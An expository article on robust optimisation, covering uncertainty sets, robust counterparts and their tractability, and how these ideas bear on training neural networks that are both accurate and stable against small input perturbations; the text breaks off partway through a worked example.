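# Robust optimisation and the training of stable, accurate neural networks

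## What do "robust optimisation" and "a stable, accurate network" mean?

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for finding decisions that stay good when the numbers in a problem are slightly wrong. Usually, the analyst states how wrong the numbers might be, then picks the decision whose worst outcome within that range is best. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski trace the idea to work by A. L. Soyster in 1973 in their 2009 textbook, *Robust Optimization*. They know of only two more publications on it in the next two decades, before several groups, including their own, took up the subject around 1997.

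Neural networks, the functions behind modern image recognition and language models, often lack this kind of robustness. A network may classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify it after a change too faint for a person to see. For many problems, networks without this fault provably exist, but ordinary training tends not to find them. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) asked whether robust optimisation describes these networks and whether algorithms can find them.

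### Optimisation problems and their data

An optimisation problem consists of a decision to make, an objective that scores each possible decision, and constraints that rule some decisions out. Ben-Tal and colleagues begin with a company that makes two drugs from two raw materials. The decision is a list of four numbers: how much of each material to buy and how much of each drug to produce. The objective is cost minus income, which the company wants to make as low as possible. The constraints say that the drugs cannot contain more of the active agent than the materials supply, and that the plan must fit the company's storage, staff hours, equipment hours and budget. Everything here is linear, so the problem fits on one line:

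$$\min_x \; c^\top x + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b.$$

The vector $x$ lists the decision variables, $c$ and $d$ define the objective, and each row of $A$, together with the corresponding entry of $b$, expresses one constraint. The structure of the problem is the number of variables and constraints. Its data are the entries of $c$, $d$, $A$ and $b$.

The company knows the structure for certain, but it is rarely as sure of the data. For example, the data list 0.01 grams of active agent per kilogram of the first raw material, but no supplier delivers exactly that every time. In other problems, some entries are forecasts of demand or returns. Imprecise execution also counts as a data error, because using 1% more of an ingredient than planned has the same effect on the constraints as a 1% error in the coefficients that multiply it.

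The nominal problem is the problem that results from treating the recorded data as exact. Robust optimisation replaces the single record by an uncertainty set $U$, which contains every value of the data that the decision must withstand, and turns to a min-max problem:

$$\min_x \max_{u \in U} f(x,u),$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the cost of decision $x$ when the true data are $u$. The inner maximum is the worst case for $x$, and the full problem, in which $x$ must also satisfy the constraints for every $u$ in $U$, is the robust counterpart of the nominal one.

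### Networks, losses and ordinary training

A neural network of the simplest kind alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The second is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\rho(t) = \max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with $L$ layers has the form

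$$\phi(x) = W_L\,\rho(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots \rho(W_1 x)\cdots)),$$

where each $W_\ell$ is an affine map and $\rho$ acts on every coordinate separately. Each coordinate that comes out of a layer is the output of one neuron. The architecture is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. The weights are the numbers inside the affine maps, and for brevity the word covers the added constants too.

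A network with two inputs, one layer of two neurons and a single output has nine weights: four multipliers and two constants in the first affine map, and two multipliers and one constant in the second. One setting of these weights gives $\max(0,x_1) - \max(0,-x_1)$, which equals $x_1$. Other settings give functions with kinks. In general, Petersen and Zech (2024) show in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that ReLU networks produce exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. To turn such a function into a two-class classifier, one can read a positive output as "plus" and a negative output as "minus".

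Training starts from examples: inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with their correct answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an output lies from the correct answer, for instance by the square of the difference. Ordinary training fixes the architecture and then chooses weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathcal{L}(\phi(x_i), y_i).$$

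Training a network is itself an optimisation problem. The weights are the decision, the architecture is part of the structure, and the training examples are the data. The standard algorithm, gradient descent, computes how the average loss responds to a small change in each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. The average loss usually has many local minima as a function of the weights, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the lowest one. It is therefore more realistic to ask for an approximate minimiser, meaning a solution whose objective value lies within a stated tolerance of the best possible. This tolerance applies only to the objective, so two networks with nearly equal losses may behave very differently away from the training examples.

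### Accuracy, stability and the size of a perturbation

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right, on the training examples or on new ones. To define stability, we need to measure how far an input has moved, and the two most important measures are the $\ell^2$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms of the change. The $\ell^2$ norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The $\ell^\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of its coordinates. For example, the change $(0.03, -0.04)$ has $\ell^2$ norm 0.05 and $\ell^\infty$ norm 0.04. The ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a point contains every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. In two dimensions, the $\ell^2$ ball is a disc and the $\ell^\infty$ ball is a square of side $2\epsilon$.

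When a network has many inputs, the $\ell^\infty$ and $\ell^2$ norms of the same change can differ greatly. If every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the $\ell^\infty$ norm of the change is 0.01, while its $\ell^2$ norm is 1. Calling a network stable therefore means little without specifying both the norm and the radius.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the network's answer wrong. The definition Petersen and Zech use has three conditions: the new input lies within the stated distance of the old one, the true class is the same for both, and the network classifies the old input correctly and the new one incorrectly. The true class must stay the same because a good classifier should give a different answer if the change turns a picture of a panda into a picture of a wombat.

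A network is stable if its answer does not change within a stated distance of each data point. Stability can be required only near the data points, because any classifier that gives both answers has to switch between them somewhere. If two points of opposite classes lie closer together than the stated distance, no classifier can be correct and stable at both. Bastounis and colleagues exclude such cases in their 2021 paper by considering only data sets whose points lie at least $2\delta$ apart and whose true class stays constant within distance $\delta$ of each point.

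A small example, adapted from one in Petersen and Zech, separates accuracy from stability. Suppose that the true class depends only on the sign of the first input, $x_1$. Suppose also that every data point has $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ somewhere between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5, with half of the points on each side. Compare three rules, all of which the nine-weight network above can represent:

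| Rule | Accuracy on the data | $\ell^\infty$ change needed to flip the answer at (0.5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the sign of $x_1$ | 100% | just over 0.5 |
| B: the sign of $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | 100% | just over 0.05 |
| C: always "plus" | 50% | no change suffices |

Rule B is accurate because $x_2$ is zero at every data point, so its large weight on $x_2$ has no effect there. But if the point (0.5, 0) moves to (0.44, −0.06), B's output becomes $0.044 - 0.054 = -0.01$, and its answer changes to "minus" although the true class is still "plus". Rule C is stable but inaccurate. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, call a model with constant output "perfectly robust yet useless". Only rule A is both accurate and stable, but a loss that counts wrong answers on the data is zero for both A and B.

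A is easy to spot in this example, but networks like it exist much more widely. Petersen and Zech prove that for any finite set of points with consistent labels from both classes, some ReLU network classifies every point correctly and admits no adversarial perturbation up to half the smallest distance between points of opposite classes. No classifier could achieve a larger radius at both points of the closest opposite-class pair. The width of the network in their proof is proportional to the input dimension times the number of points.

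Stability in this sense concerns the worst perturbation within the ball, and a test with random noise can greatly underestimate its effect. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports that small adversarial perturbations disrupted image classifiers that had withstood large random noise. A rule that adds up 10,000 inputs shows how this can happen. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the same direction, the sum moves by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$, but if each input moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the movements cancel and the sum typically moves by about $100\,\epsilon$.

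### Two ways to be sensitive to data

The phrase "sensitive to perturbed data" has two meanings for neural networks, and it pays to keep them apart.

A trained network is sensitive to its input if a slight change to the input changes its answer while the weights stay fixed. Rule B has this fault, but rule A does not.

A training problem has training-data sensitivity when a slight change to the training examples changes the set of best networks. Suppose we add one more training point of class "plus" to the example, at (0.5, −0.05). Rule B still classifies every point correctly, since its output there is 0.005. But if the new point is recorded with an error of 0.01, as (0.5, −0.06), B's output becomes −0.004, so B misclassifies the point and no longer minimises the number of wrong answers. Some error is unavoidable on a computer, because standard arithmetic stores even a number like 1/3 only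 approximately.

Neither kind of sensitivity implies the other. A procedure that always returned rule B, whatever its training data, would not be sensitive to that data at all, but rule B would still be fragile. A procedure that switched between rule A and rule C at the slightest change in the training data would be extremely sensitive to that data, even though both networks it returns are stable.

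### Easy, hard and impossible problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. They usually work with yes-or-no versions, such as "is there a plan that costs less than 100?". This section uses three of these classes.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. One example is deciding whether a linear optimisation problem has a solution whose objective value is below a given number.

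NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if the plan must consist of whole numbers, the plan itself is the proof. Most experts believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

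Σ₂P (read "sigma-two-P") contains the problems that ask whether there exists an $x$ such that, for all $y$, some easily checked property holds. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, call it the natural class for min-max problems and note that it is widely believed to be larger than NP.

Robust problems illustrate the reason for that belief. Proposing a decision $x$ does not show that it works, because one must still check that no perturbation $y$ makes it fail, and there may be exponentially many perturbations. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are therefore among the hardest in their class.

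All three classes presuppose that some algorithm solves the problem, even if slowly, but some problems provably have solutions that no algorithm can compute. A problem is computable if an algorithm can reach any requested accuracy in finite time. Tractability is a stronger requirement, under which the algorithm must reach any fixed accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

### The question of 2021

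Bastounis and colleagues raised their question after proving that, for some classification problems, no network of a fixed architecture stays both accurate and stable as the data set grows, while networks whose architecture varies with the data can be both. They called it "the big question" whether these networks are "approximate minimisers of robust optimisation problems", and went on: "would such problems be computable and have efficient algorithms?" That makes three separate questions:

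1. Are the stable, accurate networks that provably exist approximate minimisers of some robust optimisation problem?
2. If so, is that problem computable, given that an algorithm sees the training data only to finite accuracy?
3. If it is computable, does it have an efficient algorithm, or does the time explode as the network and the data set grow?

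## What can small data errors do to an optimal solution?

Like neural networks, optimal solutions to linear problems can fail under tiny changes. Ben-Tal and colleagues open their textbook with PILOT4, a linear problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. It comes from NETLIB, a public collection of problems for testing optimisation software. A commercial solver finds an optimal solution, but that solution is of little use if the coefficients are off by 0.1%.

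### Constraint 372 of PILOT4

Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that such numbers usually describe technological processes or forecasts, so probably only their first three or four digits are accurate. They except one weight of exactly 1, which perhaps reflects the structure of the problem.

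At the optimal solution, only eight terms of the sum are nonzero. The term with coefficient 1 contributes about 104,958.3, and the other seven together subtract about 104,934.9. That leaves 23.4, just enough to satisfy the constraint. If each of the seven uncertain coefficients is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the subtracted amount grows by 104.9 and the sum falls to about −81.5. The shortfall is roughly 450% of the right-hand side. Such small errors have this effect because the constraint depends on a small difference between large amounts.

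Seven errors will rarely all point in the harmful direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of errors, with each coefficient varying independently and uniformly within 0.1%. The solution violated the constraint in half of the draws, and in 18% of them by more than 150% of the right-hand side. They report a mean violation of 125%, which fits the coefficients only if the mean excludes draws without a violation. A failure rate of half should be expected, because the optimal solution satisfies this constraint exactly and any net error in the wrong direction breaks it.

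### The study of 90 problems

To see how common this is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000). They judged from the numbers which coefficients were uncertain. According to a 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues, they treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They treated all other coefficients as uncertain and applied random errors of 0.01% to them.

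In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of those, the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. (That record must come from a different constraint, since errors of 0.01% can violate constraint 372 by at most 45%.)

About one problem in seven had a solution that was badly fragile to very small data errors. The exact share depends on a crude rule for spotting uncertain data. The rule can misclassify coefficients, since 0.25 may be a rough measurement, while 0.45359237 is the exact number of kilograms in a pound, but it seems reasonable on the whole.

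Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions for the fragile problems. More surprisingly, protecting against data errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%.

Protection against errors sometimes worsens the nominal result by more than this. The 2002 survey also describes an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, where the designer chooses a weight for each ring's signal. The antenna's response should be about 1 in directions near the vertical and close to 0 in directions nearer the horizon. With exact weights, the nominal design has an unwanted response of only 0.018. When the weights are off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response rises to between 97 and 536. The better of two robust designs has an unwanted response of 0.065, with or without errors of that size. This is more than three times the nominal figure, but nobody could build an antenna that achieves the nominal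 figure.

### The drug company's two plans

The textbook's drug company shows in more detail how a robust decision can differ from a nominal one. The company has $100,000 to spend and can buy the active agent in two forms:

| | Material I | Material II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per kg | $100.00 | $199.90 |
| Recorded agent per kg | 0.01 g | 0.02 g |
| Possible error in the agent content | 0.5% | 2% |
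| Price per gram of agent, as recorded | $10,000 | $9,995 |
| Price per gram of agent, weakest batch | $10,050 | $10,199 |

A thousand packs of the first drug sell for $6,200, cost $700 to make and contain 0.5 grams of agent. The second drug earns less per gram of agent, and neither of the plans below includes it.

If the recorded data are exact, Material II is cheaper per gram by 0.05%. The nominal plan is therefore to buy 438.8 kg of Material II and no Material I, and make 17,552 packs. This uses the whole budget and earns a profit of $8,820.

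Now suppose that the batch is 2% weaker than recorded. The planned output is impossible, and the company can make only 17,201 packs. It has already paid for the material, so almost all of the lost income comes out of a thin profit margin. Ben-Tal and colleagues put the remaining profit at $6,929, which is 21% below the plan. (The data in their example actually give about $6,889.)

The robust plan has to work even with the weakest possible batches, which contain 0.00995 grams per kilogram of Material I or 0.0196 of Material II. At those strengths Material I is cheaper, because its content varies less. The robust plan buys 877.7 kg of Material I and makes 17,467 packs, for a profit of $8,295 as long as the true content is within the stated limits. That is 6% below the nominal profit.

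Adding a safety margin to the nominal plan would not achieve this. If the company kept buying Material II but planned for weak batches, it could guarantee only about $6,900. Most of the benefit comes from switching materials, and the nominal solution gives no indication that switching would help.

The robust plan may even earn more on average than the nominal plan. Suppose that Material II is equally likely to be 2% too strong or 2% too weak, and the company does not raise its output when the batch is strong. The nominal plan then earns about $7,850 on average, 11% less than predicted, while the robust plan still earns $8,295.

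### The robust counterpart, exactly

Ben-Tal and colleagues describe uncertain data as a nominal value plus a combination of basic shifts:

$$(c,d,A,b) = D_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \zeta_\ell D_\ell, \qquad \zeta \in Z.$$

Here $D_0$ is the recorded data, each $D_\ell$ is one way the data can be wrong, and the vector $\zeta$ gives the size of each error. The uncertainty set $U$ contains the data produced by every $\zeta$ in $Z$. The drug example has two errors, each between −1 and 1, and the agent contents are $0.01 + 0.00005\,\zeta_1$ and $0.02 + 0.0004\,\zeta_2$.

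A decision $x$ is robust feasible if it satisfies the constraints for all data in $U$. For a linear problem, the robust counterpart then minimises the guaranteed cost $t$:

$$\min_{x,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^\top x + d \le t \;\text{ and }\; Ax \le b \;\text{ for all } (c,d,A,b) \in U.$$

This definition rests on three assumptions:

1. The decision maker fixes all the decisions before learning the true data.
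2. The decision maker takes responsibility for the outcome only when the true data lie in $U$.
3. The constraints are hard, so no violation is acceptable, however small, while the data lie in $U$.

The assumptions suit a chemical plant, where a process that runs out of material partway through may fail completely. They fit less well when a company can wait for more data before making some of its decisions. The textbook therefore develops an adjustable version of the robust counterpart, in which later decisions may depend on the data known by then. Another version adds some protection when the data fall outside $U$, by letting constraint violations grow only gradually as the data move further away.

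When every decision is fixed in advance, a robust plan must satisfy each constraint in its own worst case, even if those worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose that two warehouses must each cover their local demand, and that the two demands add up to at most 1. Either demand could equal 1, so a robust plan has to stock 1 unit at each warehouse, or 2 units in total.

Data errors also make the wording of a constraint matter. With exact data, "supply equals demand" and "supply is at least demand" often give the same solution. When demand is uncertain, no fixed supply can equal every possible demand, so the equality version has no robust feasible solution.

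### Why not use probabilities?

Stochastic optimisation, the older approach to uncertain data, treats the data as random. In one common form, a decision only has to meet the constraints with high probability:

$$\text{Prob}\{\,c^\top x + d \le t \;\text{ and }\; Ax \le b\,\} \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance such as 0.5%. This can lead to cheaper decisions, since it allows the decision maker to ignore very unlikely data.

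Ben-Tal and colleagues think this approach works well for a call centre, where similar random events happen thousands of times and their distribution is fairly easy to estimate. They are more sceptical about problems like PILOT4, whose true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly, because they think a probability distribution for such numbers probably makes no sense. A Bayesian would disagree, since probabilities can also express ignorance about a fixed quantity, but would still need a way to choose the distribution. Estimating a general joint distribution of many coefficients takes an unrealistic number of observations. Chance constraints are also usually hard to compute with, even when the distribution is known.

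Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give some evidence of how much a wrong distribution matters. They simulated a company ordering stock under uncertain demand, and compared a robust ordering policy with dynamic programming, a standard stochastic method. With the exact distribution of demand, the two performed almost equally well. When only the mean and variance were known, the robust policy did 10–13% better as demand became more variable. This is a single application, but most companies' knowledge of demand is probably closer to the second case.

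Sensitivity analysis, another traditional tool, measures how the optimal solution or its objective value responds when the data change slightly. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) points out that analysts apply it after solving the problem, and that it typically covers only infinitesimal changes. It can show the drug company that its profit depends heavily on the strength of Material II, but it is not designed to produce a safer plan. How a neural network responds to changes in its training data is a question for sensitivity analysis, while the search for a stable network is closer to robust optimisation.

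### Is the worst case too cautious?

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend computing the robust solution even when an occasional constraint violation does little harm, because that solution may turn out to cost barely more than one that ignores data errors. They accept that their approach may seem too conservative in such cases, and one could object that preparing for a worst case that almost never happens wastes money.

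The main example is a truss, a frame of thin bars that has to carry a load at its tip. Its flexibility is measured by its compliance, the energy stored in the frame when it bends, so a lower value means a stiffer truss. The best design for the intended load has a compliance of 1, in suitable units, but a force ten times smaller, applied elsewhere, gives a compliance of more than 3,000. The robust design has a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under any of the small forces.

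They attribute this to the large set of nearly optimal solutions that practical problems often have. Solving the nominal problem tends to return a point on the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can do a lot of damage. Solving the robust counterpart tends to return a point further inside. Classification rules A and B differ in a similar way. Both classified every data point correctly, so they are equally good under the nominal objective, but their worst-case performance differs.

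This reply works only if good solutions are plentiful. When they are not, it matters a great deal which errors the uncertainty set includes. Interval sets, where every coefficient may take its worst value at once, are the most cautious choice. If the errors are independent, such a combination is extremely unlikely. Suppose that the errors $\zeta_\ell$ are independent, average zero and lie between −1 and 1, and that error $\ell$ shifts a constraint by $z_\ell \zeta_\ell$. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that

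$$\text{Prob}\Big\{\sum_\ell z_\ell \zeta_\ell > \Omega \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell z_\ell^2}\,\Big\} \le e^{-\Omega^2/2}$$

for every $\Omega \ge 0$. With 199 errors that each shift the constraint by up to 1, the worst possible total is 199. But for $\Omega = 3.255$, the bound shows that the total exceeds 45.9 with a probability of at most 0.5%. A decision maker who accepts that risk can prepare for a shift of 45.9 instead of 199.

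In the textbook's portfolio example, an investor divides $1 between a bank account that pays 5% and 199 risky assets. The riskiest asset returns 35% on average, but its return can range from a 30% loss to a 100% gain. In the worst case every risky asset does worse than the bank, so with interval uncertainty the robust solution leaves all the money in the account. A smaller uncertainty set based on the bound above gives a diversified portfolio that earns at least 12% with a probability of at least 99.5%. In simulations, the risk of falling short was about a tenth of the permitted 0.5%, so even this portfolio was more cautious than necessary. The example assumes that returns are independent, but real assets often fall together, and the bound does not cover that case.

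Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a different way to limit caution, which Bertsimas and colleagues describe in their survey. The analyst sets a budget $\Gamma$ for each constraint, and the solution must hold as long as at most $\Gamma$ of its coefficients deviate from their recorded values. If coefficient $a_j$ can be wrong by up to $\hat a_j$, the constraint becomes

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S| = \Gamma} \sum_{j \in S} \hat a_j |x_j| \le b,$$

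where $S$ ranges over all groups of $\Gamma$ uncertain coefficients. A budget of zero gives back the nominal constraint, and a budget that covers every uncertain coefficient gives interval uncertainty.

In the portfolio example, a closely related set limits the sum of the absolute errors to 45.9. The resulting portfolio earns at least 10.1% with the same 99.5% probability. This is a little worse than 12%, but the robust counterpart remains a linear problem, which ordinary software can solve.

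The nominal solution of PILOT4 can badly violate a constraint even when the budget allows only one or two coefficients to be wrong. In constraint 372, a 0.1% error in the most influential coefficient shifts the sum by 53.7, or 229% of the right-hand side. With a budget of two, the violation can reach 334%. The objection that many errors will not all take their worst values at once is a good argument against interval sets in the portfolio problem, but it does little to support the nominal solution here.

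### How the field developed

Worst-case reasoning is older than robust optimisation. In the 1930s, Hendrik Bode and other engineers studied how much extra feedback an amplifier could take before it became unstable. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision rule with the smallest maximum risk. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski regard Soyster's 1973 work as the most conservative version of robust optimisation. J. E. Falk published the next work in 1976, and C. Singh the one after that in 1982.

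In 1997, El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret published a robust treatment of least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to data whose inputs are also uncertain. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set out the general theory for convex problems in 1998. In 1999, they worked out the linear case with hard constraints in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, and the NETLIB study followed in 2000. The 2009 textbook brought these results together.

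Bertsimas and colleagues credit the surge of interest partly to this work and partly to faster computers and new interior-point methods, which solve large convex problems efficiently. The robust counterpart would have been far less useful without such methods, because it usually contains infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of the data.

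## When can a robust problem be solved efficiently?

Even a single uncertain inequality stands for infinitely many constraints. Take

$$(5+\zeta_1)\,x_1+(5+\zeta_2)\,x_2\le 40,$$

where each of the errors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ can be any number between −1 and 1. Every pair of errors gives a different linear inequality, and a robust plan $(x_1,x_2)$ has to satisfy all of them. Ordinary software for linear problems accepts only a finite list.

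Some methods build up a list of constraints step by step. They call a solver for the nominal problem, look for data that make its solution infeasible, and add the corresponding constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues instead replace the whole infinite family of constraints with a few equivalent ones. Both approaches depend on finding the worst case, because a solution satisfies every constraint in the family exactly when it satisfies the worst one.

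In general, let error $\ell$ change the coefficients of a constraint $a^\top x\le b$ by $\zeta_\ell a^\ell$ and its right-hand side by $\zeta_\ell b^\ell$. The robust constraint is then

$$(a^0)^\top x+\max_{\zeta\in Z}\sum_\ell \zeta_\ell z_\ell(x)\le b^0,\qquad z_\ell(x)=(a^\ell)^\top x-b^\ell,$$

where $a^0$ and $b^0$ are the recorded data and $z_\ell(x)$ is the shift that one unit of error $\ell$ causes. In the example, $z(x)$ is simply $(x_1,x_2)$. Since each constraint has its own worst case, it is enough to deal with one constraint at a time.

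### Box uncertainty

If each error ranges between −1 and 1 regardless of the others, $Z$ is a box. The worst choice is $\zeta_\ell=1$ wherever $z_\ell(x)$ is positive and $\zeta_\ell=-1$ wherever it is negative. Error $\ell$ then adds $|z_\ell(x)|$, and the infinite family reduces to

$$(a^0)^\top x+\sum_\ell |z_\ell(x)|\le b^0.$$

In the example, the plan $(3,4)$ uses 35 of the available 40 with the recorded data. Its worst case is $35+3+4=42$, so it is not robust. The plan $(9,-2)$ also uses 35 with the recorded data, but its worst case is 46, at $\zeta=(1,-1)$.

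Absolute values are not linear, but one extra variable $u_\ell$ per error fixes that:

$$-u_\ell\le z_\ell(x)\le u_\ell \;\text{ for every } \ell,\qquad (a^0)^\top x+\sum_\ell u_\ell\le b^0.$$

The robust counterpart of a linear problem with box uncertainty is therefore another linear problem, only slightly larger. Without the extra variables, it would need an inequality for each corner of the box. In the portfolio problem with 199 risky assets, the box has $2^{199}$ corners, about $8\times10^{59}$, while the version with extra variables needs 399 inequalities.

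### Ball uncertainty

Now let $Z$ be the ball of all error vectors with $\ell^2$ norm at most $\Omega$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_\ell\zeta_\ell z_\ell$ is at most the product of the norms of $\zeta$ and $z$, with equality when $\zeta$ points in the same direction as $z$. The robust constraint becomes

$$(a^0)^\top x+\Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell z_\ell(x)^2}\le b^0.$$

This is a conic quadratic constraint, which bounds the $\ell^2$ norm of a linear expression by another linear expression. Interior-point methods handle such constraints efficiently. The same formula applies to every ellipsoid, because a linear change of coordinates turns an ellipsoid into a ball.

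For the plan $(3,4)$ and $\Omega=1$, the worst case is $35+\sqrt{9+16}=40$, so the plan just fits. The worst errors are $(0.6,0.8)$, and indeed $5.6\times3+5.8\times4=40$.

The choice between the box and the ball also affects which plans are best. Suppose we want to maximise $x_1+x_2$, with neither variable negative. With exact data, the best total is 8. With the box, it is 6.67, and any split between the two variables achieves it. With the ball, it is 7.01, but only an equal split achieves it, because the ball excludes large errors in both coefficients at once.

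The norm in this constraint also appeared in the probability bound for independent errors, so the ball is a reasonable choice even for an analyst who models the errors as random.

### Polyhedral uncertainty and duality

Other sets have flat sides but no simple formula for the worst case. Let $Z$ contain every $\zeta$ that satisfies a list of linear inequalities $P\zeta\le p$, and assume that it is bounded and not empty. Finding the worst case is then a linear problem:

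$$\max_\zeta\; z^\top\zeta\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\zeta\le p.$$

To bound this maximum from above, give each inequality in the list a nonnegative weight and add them up. If the weights $y$ satisfy $P^\top y=z$, then every $\zeta$ in the set satisfies

$$z^\top\zeta=y^\top P\zeta\le p^\top y.$$

So any suitable $y$ proves an upper bound on the worst case. The duality theorem of linear optimisation adds that the best such $y$ gives the worst case exactly. A plan $x$ is therefore robust if and only if some $y$ satisfies

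$$y\ge 0,\qquad P^\top y=z(x),\qquad (a^0)^\top x+p^\top y\le b^0.$$

These constraints are linear in $x$ and $y$ together, so a linear solver can find both at once. They no longer contain a maximum, because the solver only needs to find one set of weights that proves the plan safe.

For example, let $Z$ be the diamond $|\zeta_1|+|\zeta_2|\le1$. Two of the four inequalities that define it are $\zeta_1+\zeta_2\le1$ and $-\zeta_1+\zeta_2\le1$. Adding 3.5 times the first to 0.5 times the second gives $3\zeta_1+4\zeta_2\le4$, so the worst case for the plan $(3,4)$ is at most $35+4=39$. The errors $(0,1)$ reach this bound.

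### The general result for linear problems

Ben-Tal and colleagues extend this argument from flat-sided sets to sets with curved boundaries. They also allow semidefinite constraints, which require a symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The entries of the matrix depend linearly on the variables. For an uncertain linear problem, the description of the uncertainty set determines the type of the robust counterpart:

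- Linear inequalities lead to a linear problem.
- Conic quadratic constraints lead to a conic quadratic problem.
- Semidefinite constraints lead to a semidefinite problem.

In the last two cases, the set's description must also be strictly feasible, which roughly means that some point satisfies its constraints with some slack. The size of the robust counterpart grows only polynomially with the sizes of the original problem and the set's description. More generally, the robust counterpart of an uncertain linear problem is tractable whenever the uncertainty set is convex and tractable. Knowing a point inside the set and having a fast test of whether given data belong to it is essentially enough.

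Replacing an uncertainty set with its convex hull leaves the robust counterpart unchanged, because a plan that satisfies a linear constraint for two data values also satisfies it for every weighted average of them. But a simple set can have a very complicated convex hull, which can make the problem hard to solve. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) classify several such cases in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*. A robust linear problem with a polyhedral uncertainty set is in P. If the set contains only the whole-number points of a polyhedron, the problem becomes coNP-complete. (For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof.) If the decisions must also be whole numbers, the problem is Σ₂P-complete.

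Tractability here refers to finding solutions to a fixed accuracy, and an exact answer can take much longer. For a linear problem with $m$ constraints, $n$ variables and ellipsoidal uncertainty, *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (2025) gives a bound of $(mn)^{O(mn)}$ arithmetic operations for deciding exactly whether a robust feasible solution exists, which grows faster than any polynomial. This matters little in most applications because the data are inexact.

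Bertsimas and colleagues show how much time a tractable formulation can save. They divided an investor's wealth among ten risky assets and cash, using 300 monthly returns. They first minimised the probability of a loss for a given expected return, and solving eight versions of this stochastic problem took about 5.2 hours. Solving 600 robust problems, with three types of uncertainty set, took a little under ten minutes in total on the same laptop. The stochastic portfolios reduced the probability of a loss by at most 2–3% compared with the robust ones. When each return was changed at random by up to 2%, at least one robust approach beat the stochastic portfolio in every case. They report only one random trial, but describe its results as typical.

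### A constraint whose worst case is hard to find

Efficient solutions are no longer guaranteed once the constraint stops being linear in the data. Ben-Tal and colleagues give a small example:

$$\|Px-p\|_1\le1,\qquad p=B\zeta,\qquad -1\le\zeta_\ell\le1.$$

The $\ell^1$ norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The matrix $P$ is exact, and $B$ is a known symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. We consider only the decision $x=0$, which is robust feasible if $\|B\zeta\|_1\le1$ for every $\zeta$ in the box.

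The $\ell^1$ norm of a vector $u$ equals the maximum of $\eta^\top u$ over all $\eta$ in the same box, since the best $\eta$ matches the signs of $u$. Checking $x=0$ therefore means maximising $\eta^\top B\zeta$ over both $\eta$ and $\zeta$. The identity

$$\eta^\top B\zeta=\tfrac14(\eta+\zeta)^\top B(\eta+\zeta)-\tfrac14(\eta-\zeta)^\top B(\eta-\zeta)$$

shows that it never hurts to replace both vectors by their midpoint, because the term after the minus sign cannot be negative. The problem is then to maximise the convex quadratic form $\zeta^\top B\zeta$ over a box.

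This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Even computing the maximum to within 4% is NP-hard. This is the difficulty of checking just one given decision, before any search for the best one.

A triangle shows where the difficulty comes from. Let

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \zeta^\top B\zeta=(\zeta_1-\zeta_2)^2+(\zeta_2-\zeta_3)^2+(\zeta_1-\zeta_3)^2.$$

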